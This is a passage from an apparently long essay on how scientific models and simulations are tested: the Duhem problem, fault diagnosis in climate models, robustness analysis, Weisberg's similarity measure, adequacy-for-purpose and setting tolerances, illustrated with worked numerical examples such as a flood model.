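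Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, goes further and defends the stated error rate even when researchers hide their failed tests. Suppose they test 20 true null hypotheses at the 5% level and report only the thirteenth, which was significant. On Mayo's view, the relevant false alarm rate is up to 64%, as in the search through 20 patient subgroups. Rubin replies that the researchers made a claim only about the thirteenth hypothesis, and that a test of that hypothesis alone gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

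Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who cared about the thirteenth hypothesis before the study, and would have heard the result either way, can use the 5%. Most readers hear about it only because it was significant, so they need the 64%, which is how often such a search would produce something to report when there was nothing to find. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can sometimes bias the scientific conclusions people draw, though he denies that it changes the error rate.

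Climate modellers can give readers similar information by recording how they tuned a model. Hourdin and colleagues found that the international model comparison project of the time did not require groups to describe their tuning. They recommended that each group publish its tuning targets, say whether it had used the twentieth-century trend, and report any parameter it had to push to its limits. Mauritsen and Roeckner published their notes on the settings and feedback in each of their tuning experiments, so others can see which versions they tried before the final one.

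## When a model with many linked parts fails, where is the fault?

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Nobody can derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of outside disturbances. If the hypothesis $H$ and the auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_k$ together imply an observation $O$, and $O$ does not occur, logic gives only

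$$\text{not } H \quad \text{or} \quad \text{not } A_1 \quad \text{or} \quad \dots \quad \text{or} \quad \text{not } A_k$$

The SEIR model's failure on the Ebola counts was a case of this kind, since late reporting could have produced it too.

Popper held that a failed prediction refutes the whole set of assumptions behind it, and that scientists must then decide which of them to trust. Mayo (1996), in *Learning from Error*, recounts that the philosopher Imre Lakatos found such decisions too risky. Lakatos thought that sufficiently clever scientists could always protect the core of a theory, even a false one, by changing an auxiliary assumption.

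### Parts that interact

A physicist who suspects a thermometer is faulty can replace it and repeat the experiment. Finding a fault this way is harder when changing one part alters what all the others do. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that complex climate models have a severe form of this problem. Such a model combines sub-models of clouds, oceans, vegetation and much else. It can have several million lines of code, according to Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*.

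O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, details Lenhard and Winsberg's argument that modellers lack "analytic understanding", the ability to say how much each sub-model contributes to a climate model's successes and failures. The sub-models influence each other throughout a run, so the output reflects their interaction. Programmers also add kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the whole model as it stands but may not suit a later version. Other parts of the model come to depend on these fixes, which are then hard to remove.

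Locating the fault can be difficult even with perfect information. Suppose, for example, that a modelling group replaces its cloud and aerosol sub-models and tries every combination.

| Clouds | Aerosols | Error in global temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0°C |
| New | Old | +0.5°C |
| Old | New | +0.5°C |
| New | New | +3.0°C |

Replacing the cloud sub-model adds 0.5°C to the error if the group does it first, but 2.5°C if it replaces the aerosol sub-model first, so there is no single answer to how much of the 3°C comes from the clouds. With 20 sub-models, each in an old and a new version, the group would need $2^{20}$ runs, or about a million, to test every combination.

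Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that tuning makes the parts even harder to separate. Modellers judge the value of a cloud parameter by how the whole model behaves with all other parameters fixed. The value may therefore compensate for an error elsewhere, as aerosol cooling can compensate for excessive climate sensitivity. A better cloud sub-model might then make the overall results worse. Lenhard finds the same difficulty in Formula 1. In 2014 the Red Bull team had persistent trouble with its Renault engines after a partial software update. The team knew the software was to blame but could not trace the poor performance to any particular setting.

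### Testing the suspects separately

Mayo replies to Lakatos that the mere possibility of an error in an auxiliary assumption is no reason to think there is one. Scientists can often find out what effect a particular error would have and then look for that effect. Critics of the physicist Jean Perrin suggested that variations in temperature had produced his results on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Perrin showed that such variations cause only a kind of current, which is easy to distinguish from the jittering. Experimenters can even deal with causes they cannot list. If they assign patients to a treatment at random, unknown influences should affect the treated and untreated groups about equally.

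Once severe tests have ruled out errors in the auxiliary assumptions, the failure counts against the main hypothesis, even if nobody has a better one. But finding the fault gets harder as the number of assumptions grows. Suppose exactly one of five assumptions is false, and a separate test of each has 95% power and a 5% false alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the probability that they flag only the false assumption is $0.95^5$, or 77%. With 50 assumptions it is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 90%, but keeping the power at 95% would take more data. If the fault could also lie in how two parts interact, there are another 1,225 pairs to test.

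Climate scientists have nevertheless traced many faults. Lenhard and Winsberg support their argument with the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989 and left many of the errors it revealed unexplained. O'Loughlin replies that these errors may have gone unexplained because of how the models were compared, not because each model was complex. The project compared models from 31 groups. The models differed in many ways at once, and no one person knew how all of them worked. Ten years before the project began, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed a "first law of climate modeling," which was to make no more than one change at a time in order to understand cause and effect.

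O'Loughlin describes several successful diagnoses. When new emissions data made a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research too warm, scientists there ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the model's cloud component, which depends on aerosols. Another team compared four models' simulations of spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the planet. One model gave colder polar air at high altitude than the others. The team traced the difference to chemical reactions on the surface of aerosol particles, which only that model left out.

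A diagnosis is more convincing if it leads to a further test. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues found that results from some of the 15 models they studied implied that the ocean carried heat northward through much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected that the models' treatment of clouds was at fault. When they repeated the calculation with corrections based on observed cloud effects, the implied direction was correct. Such a test can also rule out a suspected cause. Researchers who compared four models descended from the same code expected the treatment of rising moist air to explain the models' errors, because three of the four shared it. The pattern of errors did not fit this explanation and pointed instead to differences in how the models represented land and radiation.

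These cases refute the claim that nobody can locate faults in climate models, though O'Loughlin notes that Lenhard and Winsberg admit modellers have found some. It is harder to tell whether "the clouds are to blame" counts as analytic understanding, because, O'Loughlin complains, the term is too obscure. In the invented example, Lenhard and Winsberg would be right that no definite share of the error belongs to the clouds. But the group can repair the model without assigning shares. It needs to know that the error appears when both new parts are present, and then to check each part against separate measurements, because otherwise the repair could be another kludge.

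### Where a simulation can go wrong

In *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, Parker (2008) recommends a catalogue of common errors, which also serves as a list of possible causes when a simulation fails. The fault may lie in the equations, their numerical solution, the parameter values or the code, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible fault | A way to test for it | Sign of the fault |
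|---|---|---|
| Code | Run a case with a known answer | The output differs from the answer |
| Numerical solution | Halve the time step | The output changes noticeably |
| Parameter values | Measure them independently | The measured and tuned values differ |
| Equations | Try all plausible parameter values | The mismatch never goes away |

A comparison with data can easily miss a fault in a model with many linked parts, because one kind of error can mask another. Suppose an epidemic starts with one case and grows continuously at 10% a day. After ten weeks there are $e^7$, or about 1,097, cases. A program that updates the number only once a week multiplies it by 1.7 each time and gets $1.7^{10}$, or about 202. The equation and the growth rate are correct, but the time steps are too long.

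A modeller who sees only the mismatch may blame the growth rate and raise it to about 14.5% a day. The program then roughly doubles the cases each week, as the real epidemic does, and matches every weekly count, but the growth rate is too high by nearly half. The modeller could have found the problem without any data by halving the step to three and a half days, which raises the result after ten weeks from about 1,097 to about 3,640.

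In *Verification and Validation of Simulations Against Holism*, Jebeile and Ardourel (2019) report that the philosopher Margaret Morrison thinks Winsberg exaggerates how hard it is to check the computation and the equations separately. They conclude that each is right about some fields, and recommend wider use of formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof can rule out the code as the source of a failure, but it is not evidence that the specification describes the real system.

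O'Loughlin proposes that climate modellers keep an "error repertoire" (Mayo's term), a record of past errors, their sources and how people detected them. Before looking at the output, modellers would also write down which errors they expect, such as a particular bias from a particular vegetation sub-model. O'Loughlin suggests starting with three or four models and involving the people who built them, since much of the relevant knowledge exists only in their heads.

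### Testing from the parts to the whole

Engineers try to narrow down the possible sources of a fault by testing a model in stages. In a scheme that William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano described in 2002, engineers begin with simple experiments on single physical processes, move on to experiments that combine a few processes, then test subsystems and finally the complete system. If a subsystem fails after its components have passed, engineers can look first at the connections between them.

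The scheme works less well when important behaviour appears only in the assembled system. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) lists this "emergent" behaviour among the problems of testing models of complex systems. *On the validation of variable fidelity multi-physics simulations* (Patterson and Whelan, 2019) gives the example of an aircraft flying at around five times the speed of sound. Friction and compression of the air heat its skin, the heat makes the panels bulge, and the bulges change the airflow. Tests of separate panels cannot fully capture this behaviour, so engineers would have to fly prototypes that represent the whole vehicle.

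A simple calculation shows how a loop like this can defeat tests of the parts. Suppose each unit of heating causes a bulge that adds another $g$ units of heating. The total heating is then

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

If $g$ is 0.9, the loop multiplies the original heating by 10. Suppose $g$ is the product of two numbers, the bulge per unit of heating and the extra heating per unit of bulge. The engineers test each component separately and find it accurate to within 5%. If both numbers are 5% too low, the model's $g$ is 0.81 and the model multiplies the heating by only 5.3. If both are 5% too high, $g$ is 0.992 and the model multiplies the heating by about 129.

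Tests of the parts are still useful here if the engineers work out from the whole system how accurate each part must be. To get the total heating right to within about 10%, they would need each component to be accurate to about half a percent. This calculation works only for connections they know about, and no test of the parts, however precise, would reveal a missing connection.

Patterson and Whelan suggest that experts judge a model of an unbuilt system partly by the theory it derives from and the record of its modelling techniques. This may be the best anyone can do before there is a vehicle to test, but sound theory and a good record are weak evidence of how familiar parts will behave in a new combination.

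### The missing rule in the artificial cell

McMullin faced a Duhem problem when he failed to reproduce Varela and Maturana's artificial cell, even though no real cell was involved. He might have made a programming mistake, the published description might have been incomplete, or the original results might have been wrong.

In the model, a catalyst on a grid turns particles of raw material into links, which can join into a chain that closes around the catalyst as a membrane. When part of the membrane decays, loose links from inside should drift into the gap and repair it. Varela and Maturana called this self-maintenance autopoiesis. McMullin (1997) examined whether the published rules were clear and consistent with each other, then compared them with the published results, and found significant discrepancies.

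McMullin and Varela (1997) call the undescribed reaction in the recovered program "chain-based bond inhibition". It stops loose links from bonding when they are next to an existing chain. Without it, the links inside the membrane tend to bond with each other, so few remain free to repair a gap. When McMullin and Varela included this reaction in a new program, membranes formed and maintained themselves as the original paper had claimed. That paper was therefore right about what the program could do, but its explanation of how was incomplete.

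Shalizi draws four lessons from the case: replication is essential, researchers should share their programs as well as their data, and modellers should check whether their results hold when they change the parameters and when they slightly change the qualitative assumptions. McMullin and Varela also argue for publishing complete software. Many modellers vary the parameters, but too few vary the assumptions. Removing the original program's rules one at a time would have revealed the importance of the hidden rule, but changing numerical settings might never have done so, because the rule would have been active in every run.

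If a result depends on a particular mechanism, Shalizi recommends checking whether the real system contains it. To test whether real cells maintain themselves as the artificial one does, researchers would look for something that keeps the building blocks of their membranes from joining too early. If nothing does this, real membranes must repair themselves in some other way.

### Results that survive a change of mechanism

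Robustness analysis means changing a model's doubtful assumptions and seeing which results remain. The biologist Richard Levins proposed it in the 1960s for models of populations, all of which simplify heavily. The philosophers William Wimsatt and Michael Weisberg developed the idea. One of Weisberg's main examples is the surprising result that an insect pest may become more common if a pesticide kills it and its predator at the same rate.

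Let $V$ be the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators. The simplest model is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP - \delta V, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP - \delta P$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $a$ measures how often predators catch them, $b$ is the number of new predators per prey eaten, $m$ is the predators' natural death rate and $\delta$ is the death rate from the pesticide. In the long run, the average number of prey is $(m+\delta)/ab$ and the average number of predators is $(r-\delta)/a$. Pesticide therefore increases the prey and reduces the predators.

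The table compares three versions of the model, with $r=1$, $a=0.01$, $b=0.1$, $m=0.5$ and a pesticide death rate of 0.1. In the versions with crowding, the prey could reach at most 2,000 without predators or pesticide. In the last version, the predators have other food and are limited by their own crowding, so their growth rate without pesticide is $1.5-0.02P$.

| Model | Prey, without and with pesticide | Predators, without and with pesticide |
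|---|---|---|
| Predators depend on this prey | 500, 600 | 100, 90 |
| The same, with crowding among the prey | 500, 600 | 75, 60 |
| Crowding, and predators live on other food | 500, 400 | 75, 70 |

The prey still increase when crowding is added to the model, so a farmer who fears this effect need not know exactly how crowding works. The increase disappears in the last model, where the predators do not depend on this prey, so the farmer should find out what the predators eat. Without pesticide, the last two models give the same numbers of both species, so a simple count could not have distinguished between them.

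Mayo also recommends deliberately varying assumptions, but doing so provides evidence only about the assumptions varied. Models that share an error can all give the same false result, as the Brusselator and its variants did about when spiral waves can form.

The same objection applies to climate models. Scientists commonly use several models together to avoid relying on one, and they are more confident in a result when the models agree. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) object that people often treat these models as independent despite many reasons to think they are not. Some, like the four in the comparison of related models, began as the same code.

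Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of a large collection of models. If the errors of $n$ models are equally large and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the models reduces random error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. With 31 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 2.

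Comparing two programs has a similar limitation. Sornette and colleagues argue that it can help someone choose between them but cannot validate either, because validation requires experiments. If two programs solve the same equations by different methods and agree, this is good evidence that the numerical solution is accurate, but not that the equations are right, because both programs would share any mistake in them. A modeller who wants to rely on agreement between models should therefore list the assumptions the models share and test them against the system itself.

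## Which features of a model must match the system, and how closely?

A model must match the system in the features that affect the answer to the user's question, and closely enough that the remaining error would not change what the user does. The same model can therefore be good enough for one question and useless for another.

Imagine a town below a forested valley. When a storm arrives, the soil in the valley typically has room for 60 mm of rain, and the rest runs off into the river. A simple flood model subtracts 60 mm from the forecast rainfall and calculates how the remaining water travels downstream. For a 100 mm storm, the model gives 40 mm of runoff.

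For flood warnings, the model has to get the height and timing of the peak right, but it can be wrong about how wet each patch of soil is. Suppose the soil in half of the valley can absorb 40 mm of rain and the soil in the other half can absorb 80 mm. A 100 mm storm then sends 60 mm off one half and 20 mm off the other, an average of 40 mm. A model that assumes the soil can absorb 60 mm everywhere gets the total runoff right in any storm of at least 80 mm. It also gets the timing right if water from both halves takes about equally long to reach the town.

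Now a company wants to know how felling the forest would affect floods. Trees draw water out of the soil between storms, which makes room for 30 mm more rain. Without them, the same storm would send 70 mm into the river instead of 40 mm. The flood model doesn't include trees, so it still predicts 40 mm. Its years of accurate warnings don't support this prediction, because the forest was standing in every storm on record. To predict the effect of felling, a model must also represent how the soil fills and dries.

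### Counting shared features

Ronald Giere held that a model resembles its target only in certain "respects and degrees". *Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg, 2012) explains that this answers the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who objected that similarity is too loose a notion to be useful. Given a green square, a red square and a red circle, nobody can say which two are most alike without first choosing between colour and shape. Giere held that this choice depends on background theory and the scientist's interests.

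Weisberg tries to turn Giere's idea into a calculation, adapting a formula that the psychologist Amos Tversky devised for everyday judgements of similarity. The modeller lists the relevant features of the model, $M$, and of the target, $T$. Some are attributes (subscript $a$), such as states and patterns, and others are mechanisms (subscript $m$), the rules that produce them. If every feature counts equally, the similarity is

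$$S = \frac{|M_a \cap T_a| + |M_m \cap T_m|}{|M_a \cap T_a| + |M_m \cap T_m| + |M_a - T_a| + |M_m - T_m| + |T_a - M_a| + |T_m - M_m|}$$

The numerator is the number of shared features. The denominator is that number plus the number of features that only the model or only the target has, so $S$ runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (everything shared). A scientist can give some features more weight than others. The table applies the formula to the flood model, with one set of weights for issuing warnings and another for predicting the effect of felling.

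| Feature | In the model? | In the valley? | Weight for warnings | Weight for felling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the flood peak | Yes | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Timing of the flood peak | Yes | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Water travels down the channel | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform soil moisture | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Patchy soil moisture | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Soil always absorbs 60 mm | Yes | No | 1 | 10 |
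| Trees dry the soil | No | Yes | 1 | 10 |

Without weights, the model shares three of seven features with the system and scores 0.43. It scores 21/25, or 0.84, with the weights for warnings and 3/25, or 0.12, with the weights for felling.

Some goals allow the modeller to leave out whole terms. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become segregated even if nobody strongly preferred to live in a segregated neighbourhood. He placed two kinds of coin on a chessboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. In a computer version with 2,000 agents that Weisberg presents, large segregated clusters formed within 14 steps. Schelling was looking for a possible mechanism, not the actual one, so only the attributes count:

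$$\frac{|M_a \cap T_a|}{|M_a \cap T_a| + |M_a - T_a|}$$

The people of Philadelphia almost certainly do not all follow one simple rule about their neighbours, but that does not make the model defective for Schelling's purpose.

The score depends on how finely the modeller divides the features. If the modeller lists the timing of the peak separately for five towns along the river, the unweighted score rises from 3/7 to 7/11, or 0.64, although the model is the same. Weisberg accepts that there is no context-free way to list the features, and that the score can change when scientists' interests change. Modellers can therefore use the score to record a judgement about a model, but not to justify it.

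It is also unclear when a feature counts as shared. *Getting Serious about Shared Features* (Khosrowi 2018) considers three possibilities. If model and target must have exactly the same value, simplified models, including many that work well, share almost nothing with their targets. If the values need only be close, we need a standard for how close. Physics provides one for a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel, but no theory specifies how accurately a model of the stock market must represent the speed at which traders learn. The accuracy required may also depend on the other parameters, because an exact value for learning speed may not help if the model badly misrepresents the traders' attitudes to risk. Finally, if shared features are those that are "sufficiently similar", it is circular to explain similarity in terms of shared features.

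In 2015, Wendy Parker raised related objections, including that features often cannot be weighted separately because an error in one can compensate for an error in another. A flood model that overestimates both the rainfall and how much more water the soil can absorb may still predict the flood's peak correctly. Weisberg replied that the weight should then go to the predicted peak, not to the quantities that lead to it. This works for flood warnings, but a model used to predict the effect of felling trees must also be right about how much more water the soil can absorb.

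Parker's main objection was that the formula describes how scientists judge similarity, but we need to know which similarities are necessary or sufficient for a given goal. The flood model, for example, scored 0.84 for warnings only because the weights already reflected the assumption that peaks are what matter for warnings. The calculation adds nothing to that assumption, though writing down the weights may help two scientists find out why they disagree about a model.

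Khosrowi's remedy is to let "shared" mean different things for different features, such as closeness for quantities and similarity for mechanisms. A tester would then set a separate standard for each feature. For example, the flood model might have to predict peaks to within 0.3 m and their timing to within an hour, and include some process by which trees dry the soil.

Fang (2017), in *Holistic Modeling*, objects to Weisberg's account on the grounds that scientists don't usually compare models by separate standards. They commonly judge whether a model is similar enough by maximum likelihood, which assesses how well the whole model accounts for the data. But Taper, Staples and Shepard (2008), in *Model structure adequacy analysis*, give a good reason not to rely on overall fit, which is that it depends on every aspect of a model, including those irrelevant to the question.

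Suppose a river is in flood for 20 hours out of 1,000. One model is wrong by 0.05 m in ordinary hours and by 0.8 m during floods, while a second is wrong by 0.2 m in ordinary hours and by 0.1 m during floods. The root-mean-square error, a common measure of overall fit, is 0.12 m for the first model and 0.20 m for the second. A town that chose the first model for its better overall fit would get flood forecasts with errors eight times as large as the second model's.

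### Adequate for what purpose?

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, recommends asking directly whether a model is adequate for a purpose. Weil (1983) had already argued, in *What is an Adequate Model?*, that whether a model is "good enough" depends on what it is for and on the outlook of the people who must use the results. Parker adds definitions that make the claim testable.

A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people of a certain kind, using it in a certain way under certain conditions, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. It would be adequate for a type of use if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure, could nearly always predict whether the sea would exceed a hazardous level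 at given places within 48 hours.

The definitions include the user and the procedure because a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with how well it represents its target. Its equations may be very accurate but too complicated for anyone to learn much from them. Or a simplification may amplify errors in the forecasters' measurements, so that the model works with one method of measurement and not with another. Parker also describes a model that a Dutch team built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. It had to run fast enough for the team to explore many policies within a five-year programme, and a slower model might have been useless even if more accurate.

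A model that is adequate for one purpose can be inadequate for a closely related one. Wakeland and Hoarfrost, in *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, tested a published model of the pressure inside the skull after a brain injury against data from individual patients. The model could reproduce the effect of changing the position of the head of the bed, but not that of changing the breathing rate. Similarly, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, in estimates of future warming, but not in estimates of some other variables.

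One worry about this approach is that a model can succeed by luck. This can happen in a single instance, but Parker thinks it is unlikely across a wide range of uses. If a model keeps succeeding, it probably has properties that explain why. These could include errors that reliably cancel out, which are acceptable for a prediction as long as they keep cancelling. Sometimes, though, the purpose includes getting the right answer for roughly the right reasons.

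A tester can calculate how likely a run of correct predictions is to occur by luck. A model that is right about only 80% of floods will predict ten in a row correctly about 11% of the time, and fourteen in a row about 4% of the time. Fourteen correct predictions out of fourteen would support the claim that the model is right more than 80% of the time with a severity of about 0.96. This holds only if the floods are a fair sample of those for which the town will use the model and were not used to tune it.

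Often nobody can run such a test. Parker points out that no one wants to wait for a nuclear accident to learn whether a model of how radioactive material spreads works. Scientists can test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, success there may be only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. The Dutch team likewise could not test their model against the distant future. They checked whether one part of it correctly placed past lake levels above or below the points where damage begins, and whether experts found the simulated effects of changing the dikes plausible. They concluded that the model was fit for purpose, but Parker notes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough. Experts' sense of what is plausible is weak evidence, since they may share the modellers' mistakes.

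A harder problem is that purposes change, and the person who builds a model may not know what others will use it for. Alisa Bokulich and Parker (2021) applied the same standard, adequacy for purpose, to data models, which are roughly processed versions of raw measurements. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) disputes their view, arguing that this can be a poor standard when some people generate the data and others use them. Wallis draws on a case from research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the gut.

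Parker's 2020 paper suggests a partial answer. An evaluator can first find out how accurately a model represents various aspects of its target, and decide later which purposes it suits. The builders of the flood model could publish its errors for peak height, timing and soil moisture, and state that they tested it only with the forest standing. The forestry company would then have reason not to use it. But the builders can report only on the features they thought to test, so Wallis's objection still applies when later users ask unforeseen questions.

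The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that the standard is too demanding for climate models, because scientists often cannot tell whether a model is adequate for predicting the distant future to within a stated margin. He would ask only whether the model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose. This is fair, but a modeller who claims only to reveal possibilities should tell the user, because "felling could make floods much worse" is a weaker claim than "felling will add 30 mm of runoff", and a planner might act differently on it.

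### How close is close enough?

Once the purpose is clear, the tolerance can come from the decision that depends on the model. Suppose houses in the town flood when the river reaches 4.3 m, and the town evacuates them whenever the forecast peak is 4 m or more. A forecast that is too low by less than 0.3 m still leads to an evacuation before a flood that reaches the houses, so 0.3 m is a natural tolerance.

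Now suppose that the forecasts for 36 past floods were too low by 0.1 m on average, and that the errors in single forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The standard error of the average is then $0.6/\sqrt{36} = 0.1$ m. A 90% confidence interval for the model's true bias is

$$0.1 \pm 1.645 \times 0.1 = -0.06 \text{ to } 0.26$$

The whole interval lies within 0.3 m of zero, so the data show that the bias is acceptably small. With only nine floods, the standard error would be 0.2 m and the interval would run from −0.23 to 0.43 m. A bias of more than 0.3 m would still be credible, so the data would not show that the model is adequate.

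An ordinary test of whether the bias is zero would find no significant error in either case, since both intervals include zero. A model passes such a test more easily when there are fewer data. Dale criticises the common practice of accepting the null hypothesis unless the data overturn it, which one textbook compares to presuming a defendant innocent. Dale favours an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data show that its bias is within a set tolerance.

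The usual form of the test combines two one-sided tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. One is meant to rule out a bias of 0.3 m or more, and the other a bias of −0.3 m or less. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the tolerance. Dale argues that this procedure meets Mayo's requirements for a severe test. The claim that the bias is below 0.3 m has a severity of 0.98 with 36 floods, but only 0.84 with nine.

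The town needs a standard for individual forecasts as well, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If single forecasts are too low by 0.1 m on average with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and the errors follow a bell curve, about 37% of forecasts will be too low by more than 0.3 m. The town could also change how it uses the model. If it evacuated whenever the forecast reached 3.2 m, it would miss at most about 5% of the floods that reach the houses, but it would have many more false alarms. This illustrates Parker's point that adequacy depends on the procedure as well as the model.

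Before running a model, Beven would set limits of acceptability, which are tolerances applied to each observation separately. A model with errors of 0.4, −0.4 and 0 m in three floods has no average bias, but it would fail in two of the floods if the limit were 0.3 m. Beven also wants the limits to allow for measurement errors. If the river gauge can be wrong by 0.2 m during a flood, a limit of 0.1 m might reject a perfect model.

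Requiring a model to stay within every limit can also be too strict. Suppose measurement errors push a perfect model outside each limit 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model has a 0.6% chance of staying within all of 100 limits ($0.95^{100}$). The modeller should decide in advance how many misses to allow, and check whether they cluster. Five misses scattered over ten years might be chance, but if they all fell in the five largest floods, the model would be useless for warnings.

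### Several patterns at once

Tolerances are easiest to set when a model has one practical use. Many models of complex systems are built to explain how the system works, so there is no flood wall to design or evacuation rule to set that would determine the tolerance. Volker Grimm and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems*, suggest looking for several patterns in the real system, preferably at different scales, and requiring the model to reproduce them all at once. Even if each pattern is rough and easy to match alone, modellers can rule out many more mechanisms by using them together. The patterns also help modellers decide what to include, since the model must contain whatever the patterns describe.

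Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey used this approach to study how trout choose where to feed in a stream. They simulated fish that followed one of three rules: maximise growth, maximise immediate survival, or maximise the chance of surviving and growing large enough to breed. They compared the results with six patterns that biologists had observed in real trout, such as moving to the edges of the stream during high water and choosing different places when food is scarce. Only the third rule reproduced all six patterns.

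A hydrologist could use the approach to choose between soil models for the forested valley. Suitable patterns might include that the river rises and falls daily in summer, because trees take up water by day, and that floods are larger after wet weeks than after dry ones. A model in which the soil always absorbs 60 mm would reproduce neither, even if it predicted isolated floods perfectly. As with the 15 features of the lobster's rhythm, the patterns are less useful if they overlap. The modeller also has to decide what counts as reproducing a pattern, and may be too lenient if they decide after running the simulations.

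### When details provably do not matter

Physicists sometimes have a better reason for ignoring details, because mathematics can establish that certain results do not depend on them. They call this universality. A simple example is a population whose size next year depends on its size this year:

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t\,(1 - x_t)$$

Here $x$ is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and $r$ measures how fast it grows. When $r$ is slightly below 3, the population settles at a steady level. Above 3 it alternates between two levels. The cycle lengthens to four years at about 3.449, to eight at 3.544 and to sixteen at 3.564. The gaps between these values of $r$ shrink from 0.449 to 0.095 to 0.020, and the ratio of each gap to the next approaches 4.669.

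In the 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered that different formulas lead to the same ratio, and mathematicians later proved it for a wide class of them. The curve relating one year's population to the next needs to have a single, smoothly rounded hump, but its exact shape hardly matters otherwise, so even a crude model can give the right ratio. But the ratio changes to about 7.28 if the top of the hump is flatter, so that the curve falls away as the fourth power of the distance from the peak instead of the square. The values of $r$ at which the cycles double also depend on the formula, so a crude model might get all of them wrong.

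Similarly, magnets made of very different materials follow the same mathematical law near the critical temperature at which each loses its magnetism. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a method of describing a system in larger and larger blocks. As the blocks grow, most details of the atoms stop mattering, and only a few features still matter, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the magnetism.

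According to Shalizi, such results are one reason models of complex systems are often so simple. Statistical physicists brought a tradition of drastic simplification that works very well in their own field. But Shalizi sees little reason to think these results apply to most complex systems, "let alone ones with adaptive agents". If people change their behaviour in response to an epidemic, a detail that made no difference at the start may become important later.

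A detail can also be crucial without any adaptation. Suppose a disease spreads between people whose contacts form a random network, and each person has four contacts on average. Someone who has just caught the disease can pass it on to all their contacts except the one who infected them. Infection reaches people with many contacts more often, so the average number of people exposed by each new case is

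$$\frac{\langle k^2\rangle - \langle k\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}$$

where $k$ is a person's number of contacts and the angle brackets mean an average over the population. If everyone has exactly four contacts, this comes to 3. If 90% of people have two contacts and 10% have 22, the average is still four, but each new case exposes 12 people. With a 20% chance of infection per contact, a case causes 0.6 new cases in the first population and 2.4 in the second. The disease dies out in one and can cause a large epidemic in the other. A modeller who assumed that only the average mattered would miss this completely.

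Simple models have other justifications. Shalizi points out that a model as detailed as the system would be as hard to understand as the system itself, and that a model with few mechanisms is a good way to show that those mechanisms are enough to produce a phenomenon. But the mechanisms should still produce it when other effects are present. Without a proof that a detail is irrelevant, the modeller has to vary it and check whether the result still holds.

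### Phenomena that should not be there

Shalizi asks that a model match the chosen features and not imply badly distorted or non-existent phenomena elsewhere. The Brusselator failed the second requirement because it wrongly implied that a stable mixture could not produce spiral waves.

The flood model fails it too, and the failure matters even to the town. Suppose two storms of 100 mm arrive on successive days. The model lets the soil absorb 60 mm each time, so it predicts 40 mm of runoff from each storm. But the first storm has filled the real soil, so nearly all the rain from the second runs off, about two and a half times what the model predicts. If every flood on record followed a single storm, the model could still have passed every test of peak height and timing. The modeller could have found the fault without waiting for a double storm, by simulating one and checking where the water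 went.

Shalizi's demand corresponds to the terms in Weisberg's formula for features that only the model has. Even when the aim is to find a possible mechanism, attributes that the target lacks count against the model. For example, Schelling's agents stop moving once they are all satisfied, whereas real people keep moving house. Someone predicting how a neighbourhood will change over 20 years has to account for this difference, though someone using the model to show that mild preferences can lead to segregation can ignore it.

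No one can check everything a model implies, so the purpose again has to guide what to check. A good place to start is conditions more extreme than those in the data. Wakeland and Hoarfrost tested the model of pressure in the skull this way, raising and lowering 14 parameters one at a time until the model stopped behaving sensibly. It still worked after a fifteenfold increase in one parameter, but it broke down if the resistance of the veins to blood flow fell by more than a fifth. The tests took nine hours, and they judged this work more useful than the 37 hours they had spent measuring how the model responded to smaller changes. This was their subjective assessment of a single model, but the limits they found are useful to anyone applying it to an unusual patient.

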